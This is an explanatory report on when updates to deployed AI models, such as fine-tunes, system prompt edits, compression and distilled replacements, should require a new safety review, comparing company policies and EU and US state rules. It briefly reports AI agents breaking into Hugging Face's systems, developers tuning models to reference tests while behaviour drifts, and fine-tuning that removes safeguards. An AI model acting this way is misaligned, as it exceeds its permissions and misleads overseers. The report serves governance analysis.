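# When a change to a deployed AI model should require a new safety review

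## What changes after a model is reviewed, and what a review threshold does

A safety review is the set of evaluations, risk assessments and approvals that an AI model must pass before release. Developers keep changing their models after release. They train them further, rewrite the instructions that precede every conversation, adjust the filters around them and replace them with cheaper ones. A review threshold is the rule for deciding whether such a change needs a new safety review or can be released under the old one.

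*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares twelve company policies, nine of which contain some rule on when evaluations must happen. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 also have such rules. The rules differ considerably, and many depend on words like "material" or "substantial" without tying them to anything measurable.

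### What a safety review covers

Tests for dangerous abilities are the core of the review of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reviewers typically test whether a model can help someone develop and deliver chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research on its own.

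A full review is broader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports how the model answers harmful and harmless requests, how it responds on child safety and mental health, and whether it obeys malicious instructions planted in material it reads. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra adds resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) and how well monitors can catch bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

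All this evidence applies to one version of a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes evaluators as testing "a fixed object", with a result that holds until the next update. Strictly, the result holds only for the setting in which that version was tested. METR explains that better prompts, tools such as web search, and more computing time per answer can all improve a model's test results without changing its weights, the numbers set during training.

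A model's score on cyber tests is hard to interpret without knowing which configuration produced it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes two configurations with the same weights, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, separate programs that screen requests. When a request looks like hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, responds instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development.

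GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with more computation running in parallel, is a milder case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the base model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. OpenAI in effect applies a small review threshold, testing Pro separately only where it judges that the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

Reviewers therefore need to distinguish three properties that people conflate when they call a model "dangerous". Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do. Affordances are the tools, permissions and computing time people give it to act with. A model may be able to write a working exploit, but almost never do so unasked and have no network connection through which to use one. Connecting it to a network changes the risk without changing its capability or propensity.

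### Changes to the weights and changes around them

Developers change a model's weights in several ways. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, often to repair a fault or add a skill. Further reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that score well, which shifts its propensities towards the behaviour that earns high scores. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, on another model's outputs. If the developer then serves the new model in place of the old one, the new model is a distilled replacement. Compression stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run.

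Hosting companies can compress a model without its developer's involvement, and they rarely tell customers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined seven hosts in *Silent Updates* and found that only one, Together AI, disclosed the precision at which it served each model.

Much else can change while a model's weights stay the same. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message, is the easiest part to edit. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai service, leaving retraining for future releases. A later edit to that prompt could undo the fix without any change to the model. Filters also affect what users get. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default that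 OpenAI's own interface lacks, so customers of the two get different behaviour from the same GPT-5 model. For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds stored memory and workflows to the list, and recommends testing the whole configuration that users will get.

Outsiders can rarely tell that a model has changed since its review. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored, only Anthropic tied its published evaluation to a fixed version that customers could call, and none offered a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one evaluated. One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence. The scores measure only disclosure, and a company may retest carefully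 without publishing anything about it. Six of the nine did document substantial re-evaluation at major releases, so outsiders know least about the smaller changes between those releases.

### Two errors and their costs

A review threshold sorts changes before anyone knows for certain what they do, so it will sometimes sort them wrongly. A miss lets a harmful change through without review. This harms the people who encounter the new behaviour and every business or regulator still relying on an evaluation that no longer describes the system. A threshold loose enough to produce many misses also gives insiders a way to release unreviewed changes. A false alarm delays a harmless change and takes up time that evaluators could have spent on a riskier model. If the change repairs a safety fault, the faulty version stays in service during the review.

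A little arithmetic shows how the two costs fix the threshold. Let q be the probability that a change is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Suppose also that a review always catches the harm, and ignore the cost of reviewing changes that do turn out harmful. Releasing the change without review then has an expected cost of qM, and reviewing it has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. Review is the cheaper course when

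q > F / (F + M).

If failing to review a harmful change is 99 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, the developer should review any change with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. Nobody knows this probability in advance, so every practical threshold uses something observable instead, such as the amount of training or a benchmark score. How well the threshold works depends on how well that measure predicts harm.

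Cheaper reviews lower F, which justifies reviewing more changes. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation whose conditions it changes, so evaluators can reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about whatever stayed the same. For robots and other physical systems, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted regression tests (old tests rerun to see whether anything broke) after minor changes, and renewed evaluation after changes to core behaviour or physical authority. Both approaches are sensible ways to save work, but somebody must still judge which parts of the evaluation a change affects, and can get that wrong in the same two ways.

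OpenAI has already varied the form of its reviews. In October, it updated two existing models and published a separate set of safety results for them in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Later that month, it covered GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both documents include new results on jailbreaks, mental health and alignment.

### What every rule must settle

Anyone writing a review threshold has to choose what to measure, which version to compare the model against, and who applies the rule. People often argue only about what to measure, but the other two choices can matter as much.

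A review threshold can use measures such as training compute, test scores, or the condition of the safety justification, the documented argument that a model's risks are acceptable. A rule can also use several measures with different consequences. Abraham and Bucknall propose full re-evaluation when capability or refusal behaviour shifts beyond a set amount, updated documentation when outputs drift across a large set of prompts, and a logged disclosure when the developer modifies a component such as the system prompt. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they warn that developers may tune a model to the reference tests while its behaviour drifts elsewhere.

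The reference version is the reviewed version against which the developer compares the changed model. Companies choose different reference versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* marks statistically significant changes from the previous production model, GPT-5.3 Instant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 assesses whether the model advanced beyond the company's most capable model, which was not the one Opus 4.8 succeeded. Comparing with the most capable model saves work because the developer can apply the capability limit already established for a stronger model to a weaker one. A weaker model may still be more inclined to do harm, so the developer has to test for that separately.

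The developer usually applies the rule. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, let a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. A regulator or an outside evaluator could hold the same power.

### How small steps add up

Cumulative change is the total difference from the last reviewed version after several small changes. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language-model systems safely, gives a simple statistic for tracking it. Each version receives the same fixed set of requests and either answers each one, refuses it, or passes it to a human. The divergence D between two versions is the share of requests on which they take different actions.

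Suppose a reviewed model, version 0, refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful test requests. The developer then ships ten updates, and each one turns 20 more refusals into answers. The rule requires a safety review whenever D exceeds 5 percent.

| Version | Refusals out of 1,000 | D from the previous version | D from version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | – | – |
| 1 | 960 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 940 | 2% | 4% |
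| 3 | 920 | 2% | 6% |
| 6 | 860 | 2% | 12% |
| 10 | 780 | 2% | 20% |

If the developer compares each version only with the one before, no update comes near 5 percent, and version 10 is released without review even though it answers 220 harmful requests where version 0 answered 20. The divergence across all ten updates is at most the sum of the divergences from each update. It equals that sum when no request's outcome changes more than once, and it can be far smaller when later updates reverse earlier ones. The developer cannot distinguish these cases using only the step-by-step figures.

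Comparing each version with the last reviewed one catches the decline in safety at version 3. If version 3 passes its review and becomes the new reference, the rule triggers again at versions 6 and 9. Each new reference answers more harmful requests than the one before, so reviewers must judge the total number the model answers as well as the increase since the last review. *RADE* points out that the statistic D also misses cases where both versions answer a request but only the newer answer is dangerous.

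The same pattern may appear in published scores. On prompts about sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.810 (higher is safer), and OpenAI did not mark the change from GPT-5.3 Instant as statistically significant. An earlier instant model in the same comparison had scored 0.924. Several small losses or one large one could have produced that gap, but a comparison with only the previous production model does not show the gap.

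### Four test cases

Four ordinary changes will serve to try out each rule.

In the hotfix example, a model has begun to garble dates when it fills in forms, so engineers fine-tune it on a few thousand corrected examples. They intend to change nothing else, and the training run is tiny compared with the original.

The safety patch is a fine-tune that trains the model to refuse the kind of request used in a published jailbreak. It is meant to prevent harm, and each day of delay leaves the jailbreak usable for longer. But like the hotfix, it changes the model's weights, and it may also make the model refuse legitimate requests.

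In the system prompt update, the developer adds a paragraph telling the model to finish tasks without stopping to ask for confirmation. This doesn't change the model's weights or capabilities, but it does change its propensities, which could matter a great deal for an agent with access to email or a company's files.

A developer may replace a reviewed model with a cheaper distilled one, which is a smaller model trained on the reviewed model's outputs, and serve it under the old name. The commercial incentive is strong. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) advertised a mid-sized model, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, though Terra may not have been distilled. A distilled replacement usually scores slightly below the original on capability tests, so a rule based on capability gains will tend not to require a new review, even though the replacement has an entirely different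 set of weights.

### Five positions

The simplest approach is to set the review threshold by quantities a developer knows before running any test, such as training compute, the amount of new data or the time since the last review. A second is to require a review only after a measured gain in capability. The EU's code takes a third approach, in which the duty to update a model's safety report depends on whether the safety justification still holds. Medical device regulators offer a fourth, in which they approve a plan in advance that specifies future changes and the tests each must pass. The strictest approach is to review every change. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for companies that develop medical AI, comes close to this by treating any modification of a deployed model as a new iteration.

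Disagreement about when to require a new review is partly about facts. If a small fine-tune can do large damage, a threshold set by compute will miss the change. If nobody can measure well how much two versions differ, rules that depend on a measured change will trigger late or not at all. The choice of rule also depends on whether developers can be trusted to classify their own changes, and on what should happen when a patch is too urgent to wait for review.

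## Thresholds set by compute, data or elapsed time

Some rules require a review once compute, data or elapsed time passes a fixed threshold. Anthropic used a rule based partly on such thresholds to decide when to fully test its own models. The European Commission uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties for it.

### The case for counting inputs

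Unlike a rule based on test results, a compute threshold can apply before a model is trained, because developers know roughly how large a training run will be. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, the European Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before the main run begins, since they have to plan and reserve hardware in advance. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used in training. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic" risks, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

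Outsiders can also check the compute figure. The Commission accepts two ways to estimate it. One multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The other uses the model's size and the amount of training data. An auditor with the hardware logs and the model's design could use both and compare the results. The Commission allows an error of 30 percent, which makes no difference for a fine-tune thousands of times below the threshold.

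The main advantage of thresholds based on counting is that they leave little room for argument. A team under pressure to release can convince itself that a change in behaviour is not "material", but it cannot easily mistake 10²⁴ operations for 10²³. It also cannot lower the count by training the model to do well on the tests, which is the weakness Abraham and Bucknall saw in thresholds based on measured behaviour.

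The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, explained the choice of compute in a draft of the guidelines, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). The office considered benchmarks still too immature for a reliable legal test, and it wanted a measure that small companies could check themselves.

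### Anthropic's fourfold and six-month rule

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) divided testing into two stages. In the first, a preliminary assessment, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, as measured by automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If the model did not meet it, the policy required no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered it.

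A model's effective compute has risen by a factor of K if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Suppose a new model uses twice the raw compute of its predecessor and a better training method. If it performs as well as the old method would have with four times the compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold.

The fourfold test depended on measurement and judgment as well as inputs, because the developer had to test the model, choose which tasks to include, and decide how to draw the trend linking compute to performance. This removed much of the certainty that makes raw compute attractive, but it let the test capture improvements in method that raw compute does not reflect. Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

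The six-month test measured an input, calendar time, because Anthropic had no metric for the effect of the improvements it covered. These included fine-tuning, better prompting and better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Anthropic counted the six months from the last comprehensive assessment, so a series of small updates could not avoid testing indefinitely, as it can when a developer compares each version only with the one before. But a harmful update released a week after an assessment could stay in service for nearly six months before the test required another one.

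The length of the interval had more to do with the evaluators' workload than with how quickly models change. The first version of the policy set it at three months. Anthropic extended it to six in October 2024, after finishing one round of evaluations three days late. The delay had let its teams get better performance out of the model, and the company wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension makes sense if underestimating a model is worse than evaluating it late, but it also let a change go up to twice as long without full testing.

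On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy containing the rule with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite built around published reports on the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's list of policy changes gives no specific reason for dropping the fourfold and six-month tests. Judging by the old text, the reason may be that Anthropic considered the metric behind the fourfold test unproven and used the six-month test in place of a metric it did not have.

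### The one-third rule

The AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, broadly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible once another company has modified the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines fill this gap by treating a downstream modifier (a company other than the original provider and not acting for it) as the provider of the modified model when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

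If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10²³ if it is not. The Commission intends these figures only as a fallback, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists them as if they applied to every modifier.

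The modifier's duties then depend on the original model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, they are mainly paperwork: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, all limited to the modification. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its risks, so the one-third rule works as a review threshold for these models.

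The one-third threshold does not apply to the original developer. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. Anything the developer later makes from that run, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. Under this view, a developer could use more than a third of the original compute on further training without creating a new model. For systemic-risk models, the developer must continuously assess and reduce risk, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. A developer whose model is below 10²⁵ floating-point operations must also track whether later training takes the total over that line.

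Under the AI Office's draft of April 2025, a developer's own modification could create a "distinct model", which needed its own risk assessment. For systemic-risk models, the threshold was about 3×10²⁴ operations used in the modification. A smaller modification produced a new "version" of the same model, which might still need a fresh assessment under conditions that the office left to the code of practice. The Commission dropped this distinction from the final text, and with it the only compute threshold that would have applied to a developer's routine updates.

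The draft also set fixed thresholds for outsiders who modify a model, at about 3×10²¹ operations for general-purpose models and 3×10²⁴ for those with systemic risk. The Commission replaced these with a share of the compute used to train the original model. It wanted to treat large and small models alike, and training on the same data takes more operations in a larger model. The change greatly loosened the rule for the largest models. An outsider who modifies a model trained with 5×10²⁶ operations now becomes its provider only by using about 1.7×10²⁶, some fifty times the draft figure.

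The one-third rule appears to have remained unchanged in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) includes no change to it in its summary of the Digital Omnibus, the year's main package of amendments to the Act. Debate has focused on the 10²⁵ compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of that threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Raising the threshold would also raise the fallback figure for systemic-risk models, which is a third of it.

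### A worked example

For large language models of the standard design, the Commission accepts the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The factor is 6 because processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training uses about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3×10²⁴ operations, and one third of that is 2.1×10²⁴. Another company then makes the hotfix by fine-tuning the model on 3,000 corrected forms of about 1,000 tokens each. Fine-tuning on those 3 million tokens uses about 1.3×10¹⁸ operations.

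| | Tokens | Operations | Equivalent number of hotfixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3×10²⁴ | 5 million |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1×10²⁴ | 1.7 million |
| Fallback if the original compute is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3×10²² | 26,000 |
| Fixed threshold in the April 2025 draft | 7.9 billion | 3.3×10²¹ | 2,600 |
| Hotfix | 3 million | 1.3×10¹⁸ | 1 |

A company that released one such hotfix a day and added up their compute would take about 4,500 years to reach the one-third threshold. Under the hardware method, the hotfix would take about 42 minutes on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million hours, at the speed the Commission assumes for that chip in one of its examples.

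When the modifier retrains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out because it appears in both compute totals. The one-third rule then depends only on the amount of data, and the modifier becomes the provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The token count is a reasonable guide to how much new material the model has seen, but not to what that material teaches. For example, the rule gives the same result for three million tokens of corrected dates as for three million tokens of compliance with harmful requests.

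In this case, a modifier who knows the original compute can use 63 times as much compute before becoming a provider as one who has to rely on the fallback. The stricter limit therefore applies to the companies whose suppliers have told them least, and they can do little about it unless they can estimate the original compute themselves.

### Legal duties and backstops

A threshold that an ordinary fine-tune falls short of by a factor of 1.7 million is close to useless for detecting harm. Its defenders can reply that it was never meant to detect harm. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents the exclusion of most fine-tuning as a benefit to innovation. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and call it primarily forward-looking. On this reading, the rule is meant to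 divide legal duties between companies and to cover future modifiers that use far more compute.

The reply is convincing for ordinary models, because requiring a copyright policy from everyone who fine-tunes a small open model would create a lot of paperwork and improve safety very little.

It is weaker for models in the systemic-risk class, where the same threshold decides whether the modifier has to assess risk at all. The Commission chose one third partly because it considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But the provider may be no better able to foresee the effect of a small one. In the 2025 draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. Anthropic warned in version 2.2 of its policy, issued the following month, that fine-tuning would probably make safeguards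 easy to bypass or remove. If Anthropic was right, making a model more dangerous can take very little compute, and experiments on small fine-tunes are directly relevant to the assumption behind the threshold.

The gap is widest for models whose weights anyone can download. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer usually keeps control of the weights. The Commission considers such control an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so the developer may remain responsible. A developer that has published its weights may never see the modified versions, and a modifier below the threshold has no duty under these rules to test them. The guidelines call the one-third figure only "indicative" of a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission says each case needs its own assessment, although the FAQ presents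 the figure as a much firmer threshold.

An input threshold can also serve as a backstop, a rule that forces a review when no other test has required one. Elapsed time suits this purpose better than compute because a six-month limit is certain to be reached, whereas routine fine-tuning may never use a third of the original compute. Other rules still need to apply before the backstop does. Anthropic's version 2.2 had only the effective-compute test and the officer's discretion, and both were aimed mainly at increases in capability.

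### The four test cases

The hotfix falls far below any compute threshold. Under Anthropic's earlier rule, its review would have waited until the next six-month assessment unless the officer intervened. If the fine-tune does only what the engineers intend, that is the right result and takes little work. But the rule would treat a fine-tune with serious side effects the same way.

Input thresholds also let developers deploy a small safety patch immediately, which matters when people are already using the jailbreak it is meant to fix. But the patch skips review only because it is small, and the rule doesn't require anyone to test whether it works or makes the model refuse legitimate requests. A much larger safety retraining could trigger a review, which would leave the faulty version in service for longer.

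The system prompt update involves no training, so it adds nothing towards a compute threshold, however much it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's six-month clause covered better prompting only as a way of getting more capability out of a model. An instruction to stop asking for confirmation makes an agent more likely to act without permission. At best, a comprehensive assessment under the clause would have covered that change months later.

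The distilled replacement is the most awkward case. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model trains an 8-billion-parameter one on 3 trillion tokens of the larger model's output. By the Commission's formula, this takes about 1.4×10²³ operations, roughly 2 percent of the original compute. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute that went into the parent model. It also says that distillation, among other techniques, makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines "model" broadly. The developer could therefore argue that the replacement is still the same model. If an outside company did the same distillation and released the result as its own model, the training compute would exceed the 10²³ operations at which the Commission normally regards a language model as general-purpose, and the company would probably have a provider's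 documentation duties itself.

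## Thresholds set by gains in capability

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all have rules that depend on how much a change adds to a model's abilities. If the new version can't do significantly more than one the company has already assessed, the earlier assessment usually stands. California's law on frontier models uses a vaguer test, whether a model has been "substantially modified", and leaves companies to work out what that means.

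### The argument from inability

A model that knows too little biology cannot help someone make a biological weapon, however badly it behaves. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds on this idea by defining "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. Google accepts the severe risks of any model below all these levels, because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause such harm. A later version that is no more capable is also below them, so a second full assessment would only repeat the first.

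OpenAI observed in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A capability test can require a review when a small amount of training produces a large gain, without requiring one when extensive training produces no gain.

The argument has a condition, which is easiest to see by splitting the risk of a given harm into factors:

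risk = P(able) × P(attempt, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if attempted).

The risk of a given harm is the product of three probabilities: that the model is able to do the harm, that the model or someone using it attempts it, and that safeguards fail. When the first is close to zero, so is the risk, and an update that changes the other two has little effect. Once the model is able to do the harm, the first is close to one and safety depends on the other two. If a fine-tune then raises the chance that safeguards fail from 1 percent to 5 percent, the risk rises fivefold with no gain in capability.

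In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't defend releasing Astra by arguing that the model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. It has to rely on safeguards, which a later version can weaken without being any more capable.

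### From a benchmark score to a full assessment

Google assesses a new frontier model against its capability levels before the first external release, but may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google starts with a less extensive check. After a run of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, staff examine selected versions for a material change in capability. They consider the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They compare each selected version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small gains over several versions are counted together.

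The version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. To judge whether the gain could do so, staff may run shortened forms of their "early warning" evaluations, which test for specific dangerous abilities.

Suppose a new version of a model scores 72 percent on a coding benchmark where the last assessed version scored 60. That gain probably satisfies the first part. Under the second part, Google can still release the new version without a full assessment if the older version was far below the critical level for cyberattacks and automated cyber tests show that the new one is too. If the older version was only just below that level, a much smaller gain could be enough to require a full assessment.

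A version that fails the first part is not reviewed further, but the general benchmarks used there can miss dangerous gains in capability. Fine-tuning a model on laboratory protocols, for example, could make it more useful to someone building a biological weapon while barely changing its scores in mathematics or coding. Staff might notice the risk from the training data, but Google does not commit to running the dangerous-capability tests at this stage.

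The two-part test also omits propensity, since it counts only gains in capability. Google may accept a model that has reached the company's lowest level for misalignment risk if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. A later fine-tune could change those propensities so that the reason for accepting the model no longer held, but the test would not require Google to reassess it.

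### Anthropic's separate rules for public and internal models

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models. It must also publish an analysis outside that cycle when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy does not define the phrase and no longer includes the test that once quantified it, a fourfold increase in compute.

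When Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated AI research that significantly exceed those of every model already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This test is broader than a capability threshold in one respect, because a model's propensities or access can also make it riskier. But the 30 days begin only once Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it.

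A public update with new propensities and no new capabilities can wait for the next regular report. Each report covers models deployed up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. An update released just after that date could go about seven months without appearing in a report if Anthropic took the full six months to publish the next one. Anthropic may well test the update and publish a system card in the meantime, but the off-cycle rule doesn't require it to.

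Anthropic's own risk argument suggests why this delay matters. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and unlikely to be severely misaligned. The argument against severe misalignment rests partly on the specific processes used to train those models, so further training could weaken it without making a model more capable.

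Updates may soon make up more of what Anthropic releases. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up.

### Updates, distilled models and new tools

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

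- Every frontier model that it plans to release externally is covered.
- So is any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use.
- An existing model is covered again after a significant change in how OpenAI deploys it, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply.
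- Incremental updates and distilled models are covered when they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

In unclear cases, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides.

A covered model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI compares the results with scores set in advance. The group reads the report and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that human experts need to study it in more depth.

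The last of the four examples is partly circular, because an update enters the process if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly, but somebody has to test the update to find that out. Google addresses this problem, at least for the versions it selects, with a check at the end of a post-training run. OpenAI's 2025 text does not specify an equivalent check for every small update.

A footnote adds that models distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This follows from the argument from inability, since a model derived from one that could not do serious harm probably can't either. That argument doesn't apply to models derived from one already above the threshold, such as Astra, so OpenAI would have to show that the safeguards still work in those models.

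Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, gives more attention to tools and access. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* calls for a new "preparedness report" after significant changes that materially increase a model's dangerous capabilities. Its examples include new tools, agent software and new kinds of input, none of which has to change the model's weights. Meta must also update an existing report when a model gets more affordances, for instance when the company publishes weights it had kept private.

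Meta also uses a compute test. It requires a new report for a significant update if the update involves a substantial increase in computing resources, measured against the cumulative total for the last version with a published report, or if the model has crossed a risk threshold. If a version is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta makes a preliminary assessment before trying it on a limited share of users.

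Meta presumes that other changes inherit the original model's risk rating, even if they increase dangerous capabilities, as long as they are "non-material". Ten such changes in a row might make the rating wrong, even though one barely affects its accuracy. The clause on capability, unlike the one on compute, does not specify which version Meta should measure the increase from.

| Company | What triggers more work | Compared with | What follows |
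|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A material capability gain that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | The last fully assessed version | A full capability assessment |
| Anthropic, public models | A significant capability gain | All models with published risk analyses | A published analysis |
| Anthropic, internal models | Significantly higher risk from misalignment or automated research | All models with published analyses of those risks | A published analysis within 30 days |
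| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | The existing capability and safeguards reports | Automated tests and a decision by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Meta | A material capability gain, much more compute or a crossed risk threshold | For compute, the last version with a published report | A new preparedness report |

OpenAI's entry may change, because the company announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra was showing signs of Critical cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates from 2023, and models are now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds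 it describes.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But it rated Astra Critical under the existing framework two weeks after announcing the revision, and it appears not to have published a new version by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release.

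The August announcement shows OpenAI moving beyond capability. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it monitors training runs and evaluations that involve tools for all models above a certain level of ability. OpenAI still uses capability to decide which models get this treatment, but the evidence it requires is about propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave.

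### "Substantially modified" in state law

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

The Act does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain, in a published safety framework, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The state can then hold the developer to that explanation. This lets the definition change as the technology develops, but two developers could make the same modification and only one might have to publish a report.

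Google's two-part test appears to answer this requirement, since it determines whether a later version involves a "substantial modification". OpenAI's position is less clear because its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's safety framework under the EU's AI Act, doesn't define the term. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" from time to time run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. The framework's more specific rules on updating reports apply to models subject to the Act.

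When it published the newer document in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's list of covered deployments may be meant to fill the gap. If so, how a phrase in California law applies to OpenAI's models depends on whether a gain in capability was "unexpectedly significant".

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will therefore probably want one definition of a substantial change that works in both states.

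### Disputed releases

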